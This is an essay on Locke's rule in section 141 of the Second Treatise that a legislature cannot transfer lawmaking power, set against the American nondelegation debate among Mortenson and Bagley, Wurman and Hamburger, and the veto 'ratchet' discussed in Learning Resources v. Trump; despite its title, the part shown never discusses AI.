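# Locke's rule against transferring lawmaking power, the American nondelegation doctrine, and government by AI

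## What did Locke mean by a legislature, a trust and a delegated power?

In section 141 of his *Second Treatise*, the English philosopher John Locke wrote that "the Legislative cannot transfer the Power of Making Laws to any other hands". By "the legislative" he meant the person or body that a people has chosen to make its laws. His reason was that lawmakers hold "but a delegated Power from the People". It is harder to say whether the people themselves may transfer that power, or how far the ban reaches when lawmakers leave some of their work to a minister, an agency, a company or an AI system. The answers depend largely on what Locke thought a legislature was and how it got its power.

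The passage matters today mostly because of American constitutional law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its legislative power to another branch, but it may leave executive agencies some discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them (*Harvard Law Review* comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, 2025). Judges and scholars cite Locke for the rule, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* (*Cato Supreme Court Review*, 2025) traces the rule at least as far back as his book. According to Michael Coenen in *The Shaky Structural Foundations of the New Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the doctrine has put only minimal limits on Congress for most of its existence, but the Supreme Court is now rethinking it.

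### When and against whom Locke wrote

The *Second Treatise of Government* is the second half of Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, which came out in 1689 with the date 1690 on its title page. In the preface Locke said he hoped to establish the throne of King William, who had just replaced James II. Hardly any scholars now think he wrote the book to defend that revolution after the fact, though readers believed this for a long time. Peter Laslett, the historian who edited Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1963), did most to change their minds. John Milton's *Dating Locke's Second Treatise* (1995) reports almost universal agreement that, apart from some additions in 1689, Locke wrote both parts between his return from France in April 1679 and his departure for Holland in August 1683. Scholars still dispute the exact year of the Second. Laslett thought Locke began it in 1679, and the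 rival datings listed in Tom Pye's *Property, Space and Sacred History in John Locke's Two Treatises of Government* (2016) run as late as 1683.

Those were the years of the Exclusion Crisis. The Whigs, a parliamentary party led by Locke's patron the earl of Shaftesbury, wanted a law to stop Charles II's Catholic brother James from inheriting the crown. Locke came home to help Shaftesbury, according to the educational site The Great Thinkers. The Whigs won three general elections, but the king outmanoeuvred them, as Liberty Fund's *Chronology of John Locke's Life* records. In 1680 Locke signed a "monster petition" from London demanding that Parliament sit. So he had a real case in mind when he wrote about a ruler who keeps the lawmakers from meeting.

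Locke's named opponent was Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who had traced the authority of kings to the fatherly dominion that God supposedly gave Adam. Filmer was long dead when his *Patriarcha*, written about forty years earlier, was first printed in 1680, in time to help the Tories, who backed James's right to succeed. Pye notes that Locke and his friend James Tyrrell set about refuting it at once. If Filmer was right, kings did not get their power from their subjects, so subjects had no right to take it back. In the First Treatise, Locke argued that Adam had no such authority, that his heirs would not have had it either, and that nobody could now tell who the heirs were. He then needed another account of where political power comes from, and he began it with people who have no government.

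### From no government to a legislative

Locke called their condition the state of nature. People in it are free and equal, and no one has a natural right to command anyone else. But a law of nature, which Locke thought anyone could work out by reasoning, forbids them to harm another's life, health, liberty or possessions, or to destroy themselves. Everyone may punish those who break it. Locke insisted that the state of nature was real, because the rulers of independent countries are in it towards one another. Some modern readers think he was describing a relation between particular people more than a period of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes A. John Simmons's argument that one person can be in the state of nature towards a second person but not towards a third.

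Locke thought the arrangement lacked three things: a known law, an impartial judge, and a reliable power to carry out judgments. If two households share a well and quarrel over it in a dry summer, they have no settled rule about wells that both accept. Each has to judge its own case, and is likely to be biased. A household that is in the right has only its own strength to enforce its claim, which may not be enough. Locke thought these gaps would drive people into society quickly.

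Locke also used this point against absolute monarchy. If a king holds all the power, a subject he injures has nobody to appeal to, so the two are still in the state of nature. Locke thought the subject was worse off than before, because he had lost the liberty to judge and defend his own rights. He compared accepting such a king for safety to guarding against polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions.

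People leave the state of nature in two steps, which may happen on the same day. First, they agree to form one community. Everyone who joins must consent, and each gives up to the community the private power to punish. From then on the majority decides for everyone, unless the members expressly agreed on some larger number. Locke defended majority rule by comparing the community to a physical body, which has to move one way and so must go where the greater force carries it. He added that, in practice, illness, business and disagreement would make unanimity almost impossible, and a community that needed it would fall apart at once. Laslett calls the physical argument "rather perfunctory", and it is. It explains why the larger side tends to win, but not why the smaller side ought to obey. The smaller side ought to obey because each member promised earlier to go along with the majority.

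The standard objection is that hardly anyone has made that promise. Locke replied that people can consent tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. Simmons finds it hard to see how walking down a street could count as deliberately giving up a right, and concludes that most people never took on the obligation. Hanna Pitkin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her, reads Locke as saying that the law of nature settles what a government may do, so its legitimacy depends on how good it is now and not on who agreed to what. A majority's approval carries a good deal of weight if actual consent makes power legitimate, but rather less if Pitkin is right.

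In the second step, the community decides who will make its laws. The majority may keep lawmaking for itself, which is a democracy, or place it in a few people or in one, for life or for a term, or in some mixture. "The legislative" means whoever the community has given this power. It need not be an elected assembly, and it can include a king, as it did in the England of Locke's day, where a bill needed the agreement of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the king. The rule in section 141 protects the community's choice, whatever it was, so a people that had chosen a hereditary senate could invoke it as well as a people with a congress.

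For Locke, the legislative, once established, is the supreme power in the commonwealth, and no one else's command is law without its sanction. But people enter society to enjoy their property in peace and safety, and that purpose limits what lawmakers may do. By "property" Locke usually meant lives and liberties as well as goods. Lawmakers may not rule arbitrarily, because they hold only the powers that members gave them, and no member ever had arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's to give. They must govern by standing laws that people can know in advance, since the lack of such laws was a large part of the reason for leaving the state of nature. They may not take property without consent, which for taxes means the consent of the majority or its representatives. The fourth and last limit is that they may not transfer the lawmaking power.

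### A power held in trust

Locke called a power limited in this way a "trust". In section 136 he wrote that the community puts the legislative power into such hands as it thinks fit "with this trust, that they shall be govern'd by declared Laws". He later called it a "fiduciary power", meaning a power that someone holds for another's benefit. If the holder neglects or works against the purpose of the trust, he forfeits the power, and it returns to the people who gave it. Locke held that the people decide whether this has happened, because anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to discard him when he fails.

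Locke's best illustration of a power limited by its purpose comes from the army. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can have him hanged for deserting his post, but neither can make him hand over a penny of his money. Soldiers obey for the sake of everyone's preservation, and Locke wrote that disposing of a man's goods "has nothing to do with it".

Laslett stresses the difference between a trust in this sense and a contract. Each party to a contract benefits from it, so if the people had a contract with their rulers, they would owe the rulers something for ruling. Locke wanted above all to avoid this. By Laslett's count, the word "contract" appears only about ten times in the book, and hardly ever about politics. An agreement among the members makes the community, and a separate act of trust gives the government its power. The community can therefore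 outlive a government that has betrayed it, and can set up another without everyone going back to the state of nature. Locke drew this distinction less clearly than Laslett, his editor, does. In section 89 he wrote that a person who joins authorises the society "or which is all one, the Legislative thereof", as if the two steps were the same. But the later sections on forfeiture make little sense unless the steps are distinct.

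How literally Locke meant the legal word "trust" is less certain. J. W. Gough and Sir Ernest Barker, among others, found a formal trust in the book, of the kind a lawyer would draw up for a family estate, with the people as both its creator and its beneficiary. Laslett doubted it, because the property trusts familiar to Locke's landowning readers had no provision for beneficiaries to throw the trustees out. The English law of public office was a more immediate source for the language. In *Fiduciary Law and the Law of Public Office*, Ethan Leib and Andrew Kent (2021) describe how this law took shape in the seventeenth century. Officials swore oaths, often had to account for their conduct and could lose their posts for misdeeds. Leib and Kent find that Parliament repeatedly used the word "trust" for such duties, though they admit that the legal sense is sometimes hard to tell from the everyday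 one. Still, what Locke describes looks more like an office that can be lost through abuse than like a family settlement, which favours Laslett's looser reading.

### Delegation and alienation

Suppose a landowner goes abroad for several years and leaves a steward to let the fields, collect the rents and arrange repairs on her estate. (The example is not Locke's, though he did compare rulers to private trustees and deputies.) She has delegated her powers to the steward. He exercises them, but she can inspect the accounts, send instructions and take the job back. If she sold the estate instead, that would be alienation, because she would give up her power over the land for good and have no right to its return, however badly the buyer farmed it. The steward holds his powers in trust, which means he must use them for her benefit. He may not sell the estate, because she gave him only the power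 to manage it.

Then the steward finds that he has too much to do. He might hire a bailiff to collect the rents in a distant village, check his books every month and dismiss him if they don't add up. Few owners would object. Or he might sign the whole stewardship over to a neighbour permanently, leaving the owner's estate in the hands of a man she never picked. In ordinary speech the steward has passed on his power in both cases, and Locke's verb, "transfer", doesn't make clear which he had in mind. He certainly accepted something like the bailiff for carrying out laws. In section 153 he wrote that the legislative may put the execution of its laws into other hands, and that it keeps the power to take that work back and to punish those who do it badly. His readers disagree about whether he would have accepted the same arrangement for making laws. At the other extreme, theorists of absolute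 monarchy held that a people could surrender all its power to a ruler and keep no claim to it.

The comparison with a steward fails in one important respect. A landowner can usually dismiss her steward whenever she likes, but a people who have set up a legislative to last indefinitely cannot dismiss it at will. While that government stands, Locke says, they "have given up their political power to the legislative, and cannot resume it". They get it back if the lawmakers forfeit it, or at the end of a fixed term if they set one. The "delegated power" of section 141 therefore resembles delegation in having a purpose and in being forfeitable, but the people cannot recall it as long as the lawmakers honour their trust. Locke reserved to the people alone the right to say who makes their laws, yet he also held that under a lasting government of this kind they have no power to act until it falls.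 It is not obvious how they could use that right to approve a new lawmaker while the old one is still in office and behaving well.

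## Why did Locke hold that a legislature cannot pass on its power?

Locke packed two arguments into the single paragraph of section 141 and ran them together. In order, with a couple of steps that he left the reader to fill in, they go like this:

1. The legislative has only the power that the people gave it by a voluntary grant.
2. The people gave it power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
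3. Anyone who transfers the power of making laws makes a legislator.
4. So the legislative has no power to transfer lawmaking.
5. A law binds the people only if it comes from those whom they have chosen and authorised to make laws for them.
6. The people have neither chosen nor authorised someone who gets the power from the legislative.
7. So the rules that this person makes do not bind the people.

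Locke argues from the grant of power in lines 1 to 4, which concern how much authority the lawmakers have, and from consent in lines 5 to 7, which concern what the people have agreed to obey.

The argument from the grant and the argument from consent could each hold without the other. If a king conquers a province and commissions a governor to issue ordinances there, nobody in the province has agreed to any of it. The governor still can't sell his post to a merchant, because the king empowered him to govern and not to make governors. A surgeon who owns her practice outright can sell it, because no grant limits her right to do so. But a patient who agreed to let her operate has not agreed to let the buyer do it.

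Locke's people are like both the king and the patient, since they grant the power and also live under the laws. The two arguments are therefore easy to confuse, but they differ over who can fix a bad transfer. The king can make the governor's sale valid by rewriting the commission, whatever the province thinks, while only the patient can agree to the new surgeon. The arguments also differ as time passes, because the people who made the grant die and others have to obey. In a footnote to section 134, Locke quoted the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker, who held that we consent to be commanded if our society once consented and has not revoked its consent since. If Hooker is right, the founders' grant settles what the living have consented to, and the argument from consent adds little. If he is wrong, a transfer could follow the terms of an old grant and still not bind anyone now alive.

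The third line is the most open to dispute. A minister who writes rules that the assembly can repeal next week is not obviously a "legislator", and much of the later quarrel over the word "transfer" is about whether such a minister counts as one.

### The last of four limits

Section 142 sums up the four limits on lawmakers, and adds that the laws must be the same for "the Favourite at Court, and the Country Man at Plough". The last limit is that the legislative "neither must nor can" transfer the power of making laws. Locke adds "can" to "must" only here in the summary, but this is weak evidence that he saw transfer as impossible as well as forbidden, because his fuller sections use "cannot" of the other limits too. His argument is better evidence. Lawmakers can't exercise a power that nobody gave them, so an attempted transfer leaves the recipient with no more authority than before.

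This limit governs who the lawmakers are, while the others govern what lawmakers do with their power. It also applies more widely than the rule about taxes. Locke thought the tax rule mattered mainly where the lawmakers sit permanently, since members of an assembly that breaks up go back to living under the laws they made. He made no such exception to the rule against transfers.

According to Locke, the people never had arbitrary power to give, but they do have the power to appoint lawmakers, and they kept it. He argues that a legislature has only the powers the people granted it. This doesn't show that the people could never have given away the power to appoint lawmakers, even if there are other powers that a whole people cannot hand over.

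### What follows from a breach

Locke held that altering the legislature dissolves the government. In section 212, he called the legislature "the Soul that gives Form, Life, and Unity" to the commonwealth. If anyone the people have not appointed makes laws, he argued, the people do not have to obey and may set up a new legislature as they think best.

Locke's examples are mostly about kings. He imagined a government like England's, in which the prince might put his own will in place of the laws, stop the elected assembly from meeting, or change the way the people elect it. In section 217 he added the delivery of the people "into the subjection of a foreign power", which he said either the prince or the legislative might carry out. This is the nearest he came to an example of the transfer that section 141 forbids, because an assembly that votes its country into a neighbour's empire gives lawmaking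 power to a ruler the people never chose. He argued that people enter society to remain independent and live under their own laws, and on that reasoning it makes no difference whether the foreign ruler governs well.

A legislature can also forfeit its power by breach of trust. Under section 222, lawmakers do this if they put absolute power over the people's lives, liberties and estates into anyone else's hands, whether from "ambition, fear, folly or corruption". The people may act before the damage is done. Locke wrote that telling them they may act only once their old legislature is gone amounts to telling them to be slaves first and then take care of their liberty.

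Locke knew that this sounded like an invitation to constant rebellion. He replied that people are slow to leave their old forms of government, will put up with great mistakes, and stir only after "a long train of abuses". That reluctance makes government more stable, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce. Locke provided for no court that could annul a transfer and leave the legislature in place. If an assembly let a minister set the rate of one small duty, and that counted as a transfer, the minister's rate would be void in theory, but nobody would do anything about it.

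Locke also wavered over who could act once the government had dissolved. In section 212 he leaves everyone "at the disposure of his own Will", as though the community had dissolved too. But his argument in section 220 depends on the people still being able to choose a new legislative together.

### The comparison with agency law

A similar rule in private business applies to agents, who act for another person, the principal. The Latin maxim *delegata potestas non potest delegari* means that delegated power cannot be delegated further. Kreft's *Non Potest Delegari* (2025) builds a defence of the American nondelegation doctrine on this rule and opens with an English case, *Catlin v. Bell* (1815). A woman had given a ship's master some hats to sell in the West Indies. He couldn't sell them there, so he passed them to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court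 ruled against him because she had placed a "special confidence" in him, and he had no right to hand her goods to another.

The master lost because he had no right to involve somebody else in the decision, even though he did not cause the earthquake and may well have thought Caracas the better market. Locke's argument from the grant likewise implies that a legislature exceeds its authority when it passes its power to someone else, even someone wiser than itself.

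The usual reason given for the rule is personal trust. The American judge Joseph Story, whose 1839 treatise gave the maxim much of its later weight, explained that a principal relies on the agent's ability and integrity and may know nothing about a stranger's. This reason applies only partly to legislatures, since a people that sets up a hereditary senate can know nothing about the founding senators' grandchildren. Kreft accepts that Congress may have no personal qualities in this sense, and points instead to institutional ones, such as its many members, its two houses and its frequent elections. Locke's wording fits this version fairly well, because his people agree to laws made "by such Men, and in such Forms". They trust partly in a procedure, so they have not agreed to a substitute who uses a different one, however capable he is.

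Eggert (2021), in *Originalism Isn't What It Used to Be*, a critique of the nondelegation doctrine, reports that the maxim seems to have begun as a printer's error. The evidence, from Duff and Whiteside (1929) in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, supports a slightly different claim, that the error is in printed editions of Bracton, the medieval treatise on English law. Editions from 1569 onwards contained a clause meaning that delegated jurisdiction cannot be delegated, but the good manuscripts have *nec* where the printer put *non*. With that corrected, the passage means that the king cannot delegate his jurisdiction so completely that he no longer has the primary power. This is nearly the opposite rule, since it permits delegation as long as the person delegating stays in charge.

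But Duff and Whiteside also found the maxim in older commentaries on Roman and church law, where it restricted judges who were themselves delegates. In their account, the printer explains why the maxim became popular among English lawyers, but not where it came from. The jurist Edward Coke applied it to the court of exchequer, which could not send out commissioners to try disputes over compulsory knighthood and had to try them itself.

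These problems do little to weaken Locke's argument. His remark that lawmakers cannot pass on what is "but a delegated Power" sounds like an English version of the maxim, but he went on to give a reason for it, and a misprint in Bracton doesn't affect that reason. The problems matter more for anyone who relies on the maxim's age and authority.

### When the grant does not mention transfer

Kreft lists three exceptions to the rule for agents: the principal may expressly permit subdelegation, an established custom may allow it, or the task may be "ministerial", meaning routine work that takes little judgement. Story would also infer permission where subdelegation was indispensable to the purpose, or where both sides understood that the business might be done that way. Duff and Whiteside remark drily that, on this view, authority cannot be redelegated "unless there is some reason why it should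 be". The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whom Eggert quotes, think the exceptions "give away the game". Eggert also cites an American case from 1809, *Hunt v. Burrel*, in which the court held that a deputy could not assign his whole power but could appoint a servant or bailiff for a particular act.

If the founders had expressly authorised their assembly to appoint other lawmakers, the second line of the argument from the grant would be false, and the argument would fail. (Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century writer on natural law, later considered whether the people can give such permission after the original grant.) A grant that doesn't mention the matter is a harder case. Locke read such a grant strictly. He held that the legislative's power "can be no other, than what that positive Grant conveyed", so if the people did not include a power to appoint lawmakers, the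 legislative does not have one.

Kreft reaches the same result for Congress by ruling out each exception. The Constitution contains no express permission. No custom of subdelegation could have existed, because the separation of powers was new. And a rule that coerces citizens is never merely ministerial. Eggert answers that Congress has delegated since the founding, so the custom now exists. But a habit an agent forms after taking the job is weak evidence of what the principal originally meant. It counts for more if the principal knew about it and didn't object, which is arguably true of American voters.

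Still, the strict answer can't be quite right, because no grant lists everything. An assembly needs clerks to draft its bills and printers to publish them, and nobody supposes that the people had to authorise each one, because some powers come with the task. But a power to get help with making laws is easier to read into a grant than a power to install a replacement. So a grant that doesn't mention transfer supports a presumption against it, which good evidence of what the people intended might overcome. Duff and Whiteside gave the maxim a similarly limited role. They thought it might settle who bears the burden of proof in a particular case.

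Locke's own history makes it hard to insist that the people's grant of power had exact terms. In section 94 he supposed that the earliest peoples let some "good and excellent Man" rule them by tacit consent, with no safeguard except their belief in his uprightness. They learned better under his successors and moved lawmaking into assemblies. Those first grants had no terms at all, including any about transfer. Locke often inferred what a people had granted from what they could sensibly have wanted. "It cannot be supposed", he wrote in section 137, that they meant to give anyone absolute arbitrary power. It is therefore unclear whether the grant in section 141 was something people once did or something he inferred.

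### Hume's objection that nobody made the grant

The Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that existing governments rest on any such act of consent. He conceded that consent must have played a part at first, since no man is strong enough to subdue a multitude alone. But he argued that this agreement was too old, and had been followed by too many changes of government, to keep any authority. He held that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the revolution that gave the throne to William III, whom Locke supported, "the majority of seven hundred" decided for nearly ten million people. Hume estimated that fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey Athens's laws ever voted on one.

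If Hume was right, both of Locke's arguments are weakened. If the people never granted the legislature its power, there are no terms of a grant for it to exceed. And if people owe obedience to rulers they never chose, their choice is not what makes a law binding. Hume thought people must obey because society could not survive without government. He argued that a promise to obey adds nothing to this reason, since we must keep promises only because society could not survive otherwise.

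Hume also discussed a case very close to the one in section 141. Louis XIV of France issued an edict that put his illegitimate sons in line for the throne if the legitimate princes died out. The legitimate princes protested that the French nation had chosen Hugh Capet and his descendants to rule, and had tacitly kept the right to choose a new family if that one failed. This is essentially Locke's argument from the grant. The comte de Boulainvilliers, who defended the edict, replied that Capet had usurped the throne and got the estates to recognise him afterwards. Hume thought the edict would have had "some authority". He warned that violent innovations are dangerous even when a legislature attempts them, but that is an objection to disorder, and it weakens as people get used to the new ruler.

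Hume's weakest argument against Locke is an appeal to common opinion, which would also have supported slavery for much of history. Hume cited Locke's claims that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government and that taxes need consent, and he took their conflict with the practice of most of mankind as clear proof that Locke was wrong.

One reply is that people make the grant tacitly, by living under a government they could leave. Hume asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to go. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The reply also undermines section 141. If staying amounts to consent, people who stay after a transfer have consented to the new lawmaker, and the rule forbids nothing. Hume imagined a usurper whose disciplined troops keep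 a country quiet for a dozen years, and he too would have the people's consent by this reasoning. Besides, a man's continued residence can't show whether he authorised his lawmakers to appoint others.

A better reply gives up the historical claim and treats the grant as a test of legitimacy. It asks whether free and equal people, who knew what they wanted a government for, would have given their lawmakers this power. Hanna Pitkin's reading of Locke suggests this approach, as does Locke's habit of asking what people could be supposed to intend. The test applies even to governments founded by conquest, because a government can fail it whatever its origins. It also supports the ban on transfer fairly well, since people who care who rules them would be unlikely to let their rulers pick replacements without asking. But the ban becomes less absolute, because sensible people might accept a narrow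 transfer that the assembly could undo. The case against a new lawmaker also comes to rest on a judgement that people would not have chosen it, rather than on the fact that they did not, and supporters of the transfer will dispute that judgement.

Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, and complained only that it hardly ever does. A written constitution approved by voters offers one more answer to his objection, because it records a grant of power in terms that anyone can read. A legislature that claims its authority from that document can't easily claim more than the document gives. But many people who must obey may have had no vote on it, and after a few generations nobody who voted is alive. As Hume pointed out, consent theory then works only if the fathers' consent binds their children, which he said republican writers would never allow.

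## Does Locke's rule forbid lending lawmaking power or only giving it away?

Someone who accepts both of Locke's arguments still has to decide what counts as a transfer. An assembly might let a minister set the duty on wine while keeping the right to cancel his rates and take back the power. Or it might give a king all its powers forever and disband. Locke plainly ruled out the second. American lawyers disagree about whether he also ruled out the first. This matters to them because most of what executive agencies do looks more like setting the wine duty.

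### The case for a ban on permanent gifts only

The legal scholars Mortenson and Bagley argued in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that Locke's rule does not reach cases like the wine duty. They say he used "transfer" as the property law of his time did, to mean handing something over with no right to have it back, and "delegation" to mean giving someone a power while keeping the right to supervise its use and at some point resume it. Locke opens Section 141 by saying that the legislative cannot "transfer" a power that is itself "delegated", and they take this as a sign that he meant different things by the two words. If they are right, his rule forbids legislatures to give lawmaking power away but not to lend it.

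Mortenson and Bagley support this with passages from elsewhere in the *Two Treatises*. In section 88 of the First Treatise, Locke asks why children inherit from parents who die "without actually transferring their right to another". In section 100 he says a father "cannot alien" his power over his child, and may perhaps forfeit some of it "but cannot transfer it". In section 238 of the Second Treatise, a king who subjects his kingdom to a foreign ruler loses his own power by this "alienation" but transfers no right to the foreigner. For Locke's use of "delegation", they cite section 212, where lawmakers hold their authority "by the delegation of the society" and the people may in some cases set up a new legislative.

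Section 100 is the best of these, because Locke treats "alien" and "transfer" as the same thing there. Section 88 shows only that a bequest is one kind of transfer. In section 238, Locke chose the English words, but he was translating the Latin of William Barclay, a Scottish defender of absolute monarchy. He did so to show that even Barclay let subjects resist a king in some cases.

Mortenson and Bagley's argument is stronger when it draws on the theories in circulation when Locke wrote. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty, distinguished a ruler who holds power by an office, a commission or a revocable grant from one who has received it outright. Only the second is sovereign, because the people have "renounced and alienated" their power, as an owner does when he gives away both possession and title. Francis Bacon made a similar claim about English law. If Parliament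 enacted that there should be no more Parliaments and that the king should have its authority, he wrote, "this act were good in Law". A people whose representatives had done this would have no claim against a king who abused his power, and Mortenson and Bagley read section 141 as Locke's answer.

They don't show that Locke had either passage in mind. His named opponent was Filmer, who traced the power of kings to Adam and so didn't need to claim that the people had surrendered their power. But Locke certainly rejected the surrender theory, since in section 149 he denied that any society has the power to deliver itself up to someone else's "absolute will".

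Locke could also have drawn on the distinction between lending and giving. His contemporary Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, wrote that some kinds of authority "cannot be transferred from us to another", but that delegates may exercise them if their authority still comes entirely from the original holder. He thought that kings set up by the people could use ministers to exercise the right to rule but could not transfer it. In the next century Thomas Rutherforth applied section 141 to permanent gifts, calling Locke's reasoning "decisive" on whether a ruler may alienate his power. But Rutherforth was discussing alienation there, so this doesn't show that he thought the section covered nothing else.

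### Objections from Locke's words and reasons

Another legal scholar, Wurman, replied the same year in *Nondelegation at the Founding* by citing section 135, where Locke says lawmakers cannot have arbitrary power because "no Body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". The transfer here is the people's original grant of power to the legislature. Wurman argues that Mortenson and Bagley have to call this grant a delegation, because otherwise Locke would agree with Bodin that the people had given their power away. He concludes that "transfer" in section 135 means delegation.

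This shows that Locke used his terms less consistently than Mortenson and Bagley's argument requires, but perhaps not much more. The maxim in section 135 is true of both sales and loans. The original grant is not an ordinary loan either, since the people under a lasting government cannot take it back while their lawmakers behave. This is also a problem for Mortenson and Bagley, because Locke calls this power "delegated" in section 141 even though its givers cannot recall it at will. He even used "alienable" loosely. In section 69 of the Second Treatise, he applied it to a father's charge of his son's education because a man may put this "in other hands", and his example was an apprenticeship, which is temporary. Counting Locke's uses of these words will not settle what he meant in section 141.

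Wurman also objects that a ban on permanent alienation would forbid nothing. No Congress can bind the next one, so a later Congress could always repeal a law that gave its power away. Mortenson and Bagley more or less concede this. They say Congress would have to abolish itself to break the rule, with a statute transferring all its authority to the President "irrevocably and in perpetuity", and that even this would fail for the same reason.

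Bacon would not have accepted the inference. He agreed that a Parliament cannot bind itself while it keeps its authority, but he held that it could put an end to itself. He wrote that a man can kill another man but cannot keep him alive and stop him breathing. The rule about successors protects only a legislature that will have successors. The US Constitution provides for another Congress, so a ban on alienation adds very little there. But Locke was writing about governments in general, and the ban would add a lot in a country whose lawyers agreed with Bacon. Wurman's objection is therefore a reason not to use this version of the rule in American law, but hardly a reason not to attribute it to Locke.

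Hamburger (2020), in *Delegating or Divesting?*, argues that Locke's rule also forbids lending lawmaking power, relying more on Locke's reasons than on his verbs. Early in the Second Treatise, Locke says that people in society are free when they live under no law "but what that legislative shall enact". In section 142 he tells lawmakers not to "place" their power "any where but where the People have", which covers lending the power as well as giving it away. In section 212 he denies authority to anyone who makes laws without the people's appointment, and he makes no exception for someone the legislature could dismiss.

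Hamburger describes an early political use of section 141. In 1716 a Parliament elected for three years passed the Septennial Act, which extended its own term to seven, and John Snell, a Tory from Gloucester, quoted Locke against it. Hamburger describes the act as a delegation from a three-year Parliament to a seven-year one, revocable until the first three years ran out. That description is strained, since the same men kept the same power and the voters lost an election. Still, Snell was using Locke against something short of permanent surrender. He complained that lawmakers had exceeded the terms of their grant, an objection that would have had force whether "transfer" includes lending power or means only giving it away.

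### What Locke allowed a legislature to lend

Section 153 provides better evidence, because Locke does describe a loan there. He says that lawmakers who have put the execution of their laws "into other hands" have "a power still to resume it" when they find cause. In section 141 he uses almost the same phrase when he says that lawmakers may not place the making of laws "in other hands", but he doesn't mention resuming it. Mortenson and Bagley could reply that he was describing a gift, which the giver has no right to take back. It seems more natural to think that Locke knew how to describe a loan, and offered one for executing laws but not for making them.

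Other passages are easier to reconcile with lending. In section 152, Locke says that subordinate officials have only the authority given by "positive grant and commission" and all answer to some other power. He doesn't describe each kind because they vary so much between countries. In section 134, he denies the force of law to any edict that "has not its Sanction from that Legislative" which the public has chosen. But he never said whether a legislature can sanction rules in advance, by authorising someone else to make them, or has to approve each one. If Parliament can sanction rules in advance, a by-law that a town council makes under an act of Parliament is valid, and a minister's wine duty could be valid in the same way. If Parliament has to approve each rule, neither is valid without that approval.

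In a reply to their critics, Mortenson and Bagley (2022) offer another way to bring the minister within section 153. They argue that in eighteenth-century theory the same rule could be both legislative and executive, depending on which relationship one emphasised. On this view, an official who makes a rule because a statute tells him to is carrying out the statute. If Locke had thought this, lawmakers could lend rulemaking as freely as any other part of execution. But he says in section 153 that new laws are needed only now and then, while existing laws need executing all the time, which seems to distinguish making rules from applying them.

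Locke did allow the executive some discretion. In section 158 he defends "prerogative", the prince's power to act for the public good in "unforeseen and uncertain occurrences" that fixed laws could not safely direct. That description covers a minister who closes a port when plague breaks out, but not one who writes a permanent code for every port in the country.

Locke therefore forbids a legislature to surrender lawmaking for good, but he allows it to lend the execution of its laws if it can take the work back. He leaves open whether it may lend rulemaking on the same condition. Permanent surrender was probably the danger he had most in mind, but his argument from consent also counts against a loan, at least when the borrower makes rules that the assembly never considers. In *Nondelegation Blues*, Hamburger (2022) proposes letting agencies go on drafting binding rules but requiring Congress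 to enact them, which would satisfy even a strict reader of Locke.

### A majority to lend, two thirds to recover

The view that Locke permitted lending lawmaking power assumes that the legislature can get the power back. Locke saw in section 152 how this might fail. An executive with no share in lawmaking is accountable to the legislature, which may replace him "at pleasure". But a king whose consent every law requires is "no more subordinate than he himself shall think fit", which Locke expected to be "but very little". The American President has a weaker form of this protection, since he can veto a bill and Congress can override him only with two thirds of the votes in each house.

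Congress can give the President a power by majority vote, but if he vetoes the repeal, it needs two thirds of each house to take the power back. The House of Representatives has 435 members and the Senate has 100. If everyone votes, a bill letting the President set import duties can pass with 218 representatives and 51 senators, though Senate rules often require 60 votes to end debate first. The President will probably sign it, since it gives him power. If 280 representatives and 65 senators vote to take the power back ten years later, he can veto their bill, and overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. He can therefore keep the power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

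John Randolph gave this warning in the House in 1803, when he opposed a law giving President Jefferson complete power to make rules for the Louisiana Territory. In the speech, which Wurman quotes, he said that the executive with "a small minority of either House, may prevent its resumption". Mortenson and Bagley use the territories to argue the opposite. They cite *National Bank v. County of Yankton* (1880), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress kept full authority over territorial governments and could cancel their laws, and they say the same is true when Congress delegates to the executive. Wurman replies convincingly that a territorial legislature was subordinate to Congress and, unlike the President, could not veto a bill taking its powers away.

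Wurman concludes that delegating lawmaking power to the President in effect alienates it. Hamburger reaches the same conclusion by defining a delegated power as one that the giver can take back at its own discretion, as a cabinet secretary can take work back from a subordinate. Congress cannot predictably recover what it gives the President, so he says it has "divested" itself of that power. He prefers this word because the Constitution says that legislative powers "shall be vested" in Congress. But his definition is stricter than Locke's usage, since the people in Locke's theory cannot take back their "delegated" power at their own discretion.

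The issue came up again on 5 November 2025, when the Supreme Court heard oral argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a challenge to tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute. The Solicitor General, arguing for the government, pointed out that Congress could amend the statute if it disliked what the President did with it. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that there was a "serious retrieval problem", because Congress delegates by a bare majority and "can't take that back without a super majority". He called the result a "one-way ratchet" that gradually moves power to the executive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same concern. The Court later ruled that the statute did not authorise the tariffs.

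A President can veto the repeal of any law he likes, including a tax cut, and the next President may sign what this one vetoed. But a veto that saves a tax cut preserves it as Congress wrote it. When a veto preserves a delegation, the President can go on issuing new rules that Congress has never voted on, and a majority of both houses cannot stop him.

### When a loan has become a gift

Some delegations are easier to undo than others. The lawyer Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, suggests that courts should consider how hard it is for Congress to take power back as one factor among several when they judge whether a delegation is constitutional. He finds the problem worst when Congress gives power to the President, or to officers whom the President can dismiss at will, and the statute contains nothing to help Congress recover it.

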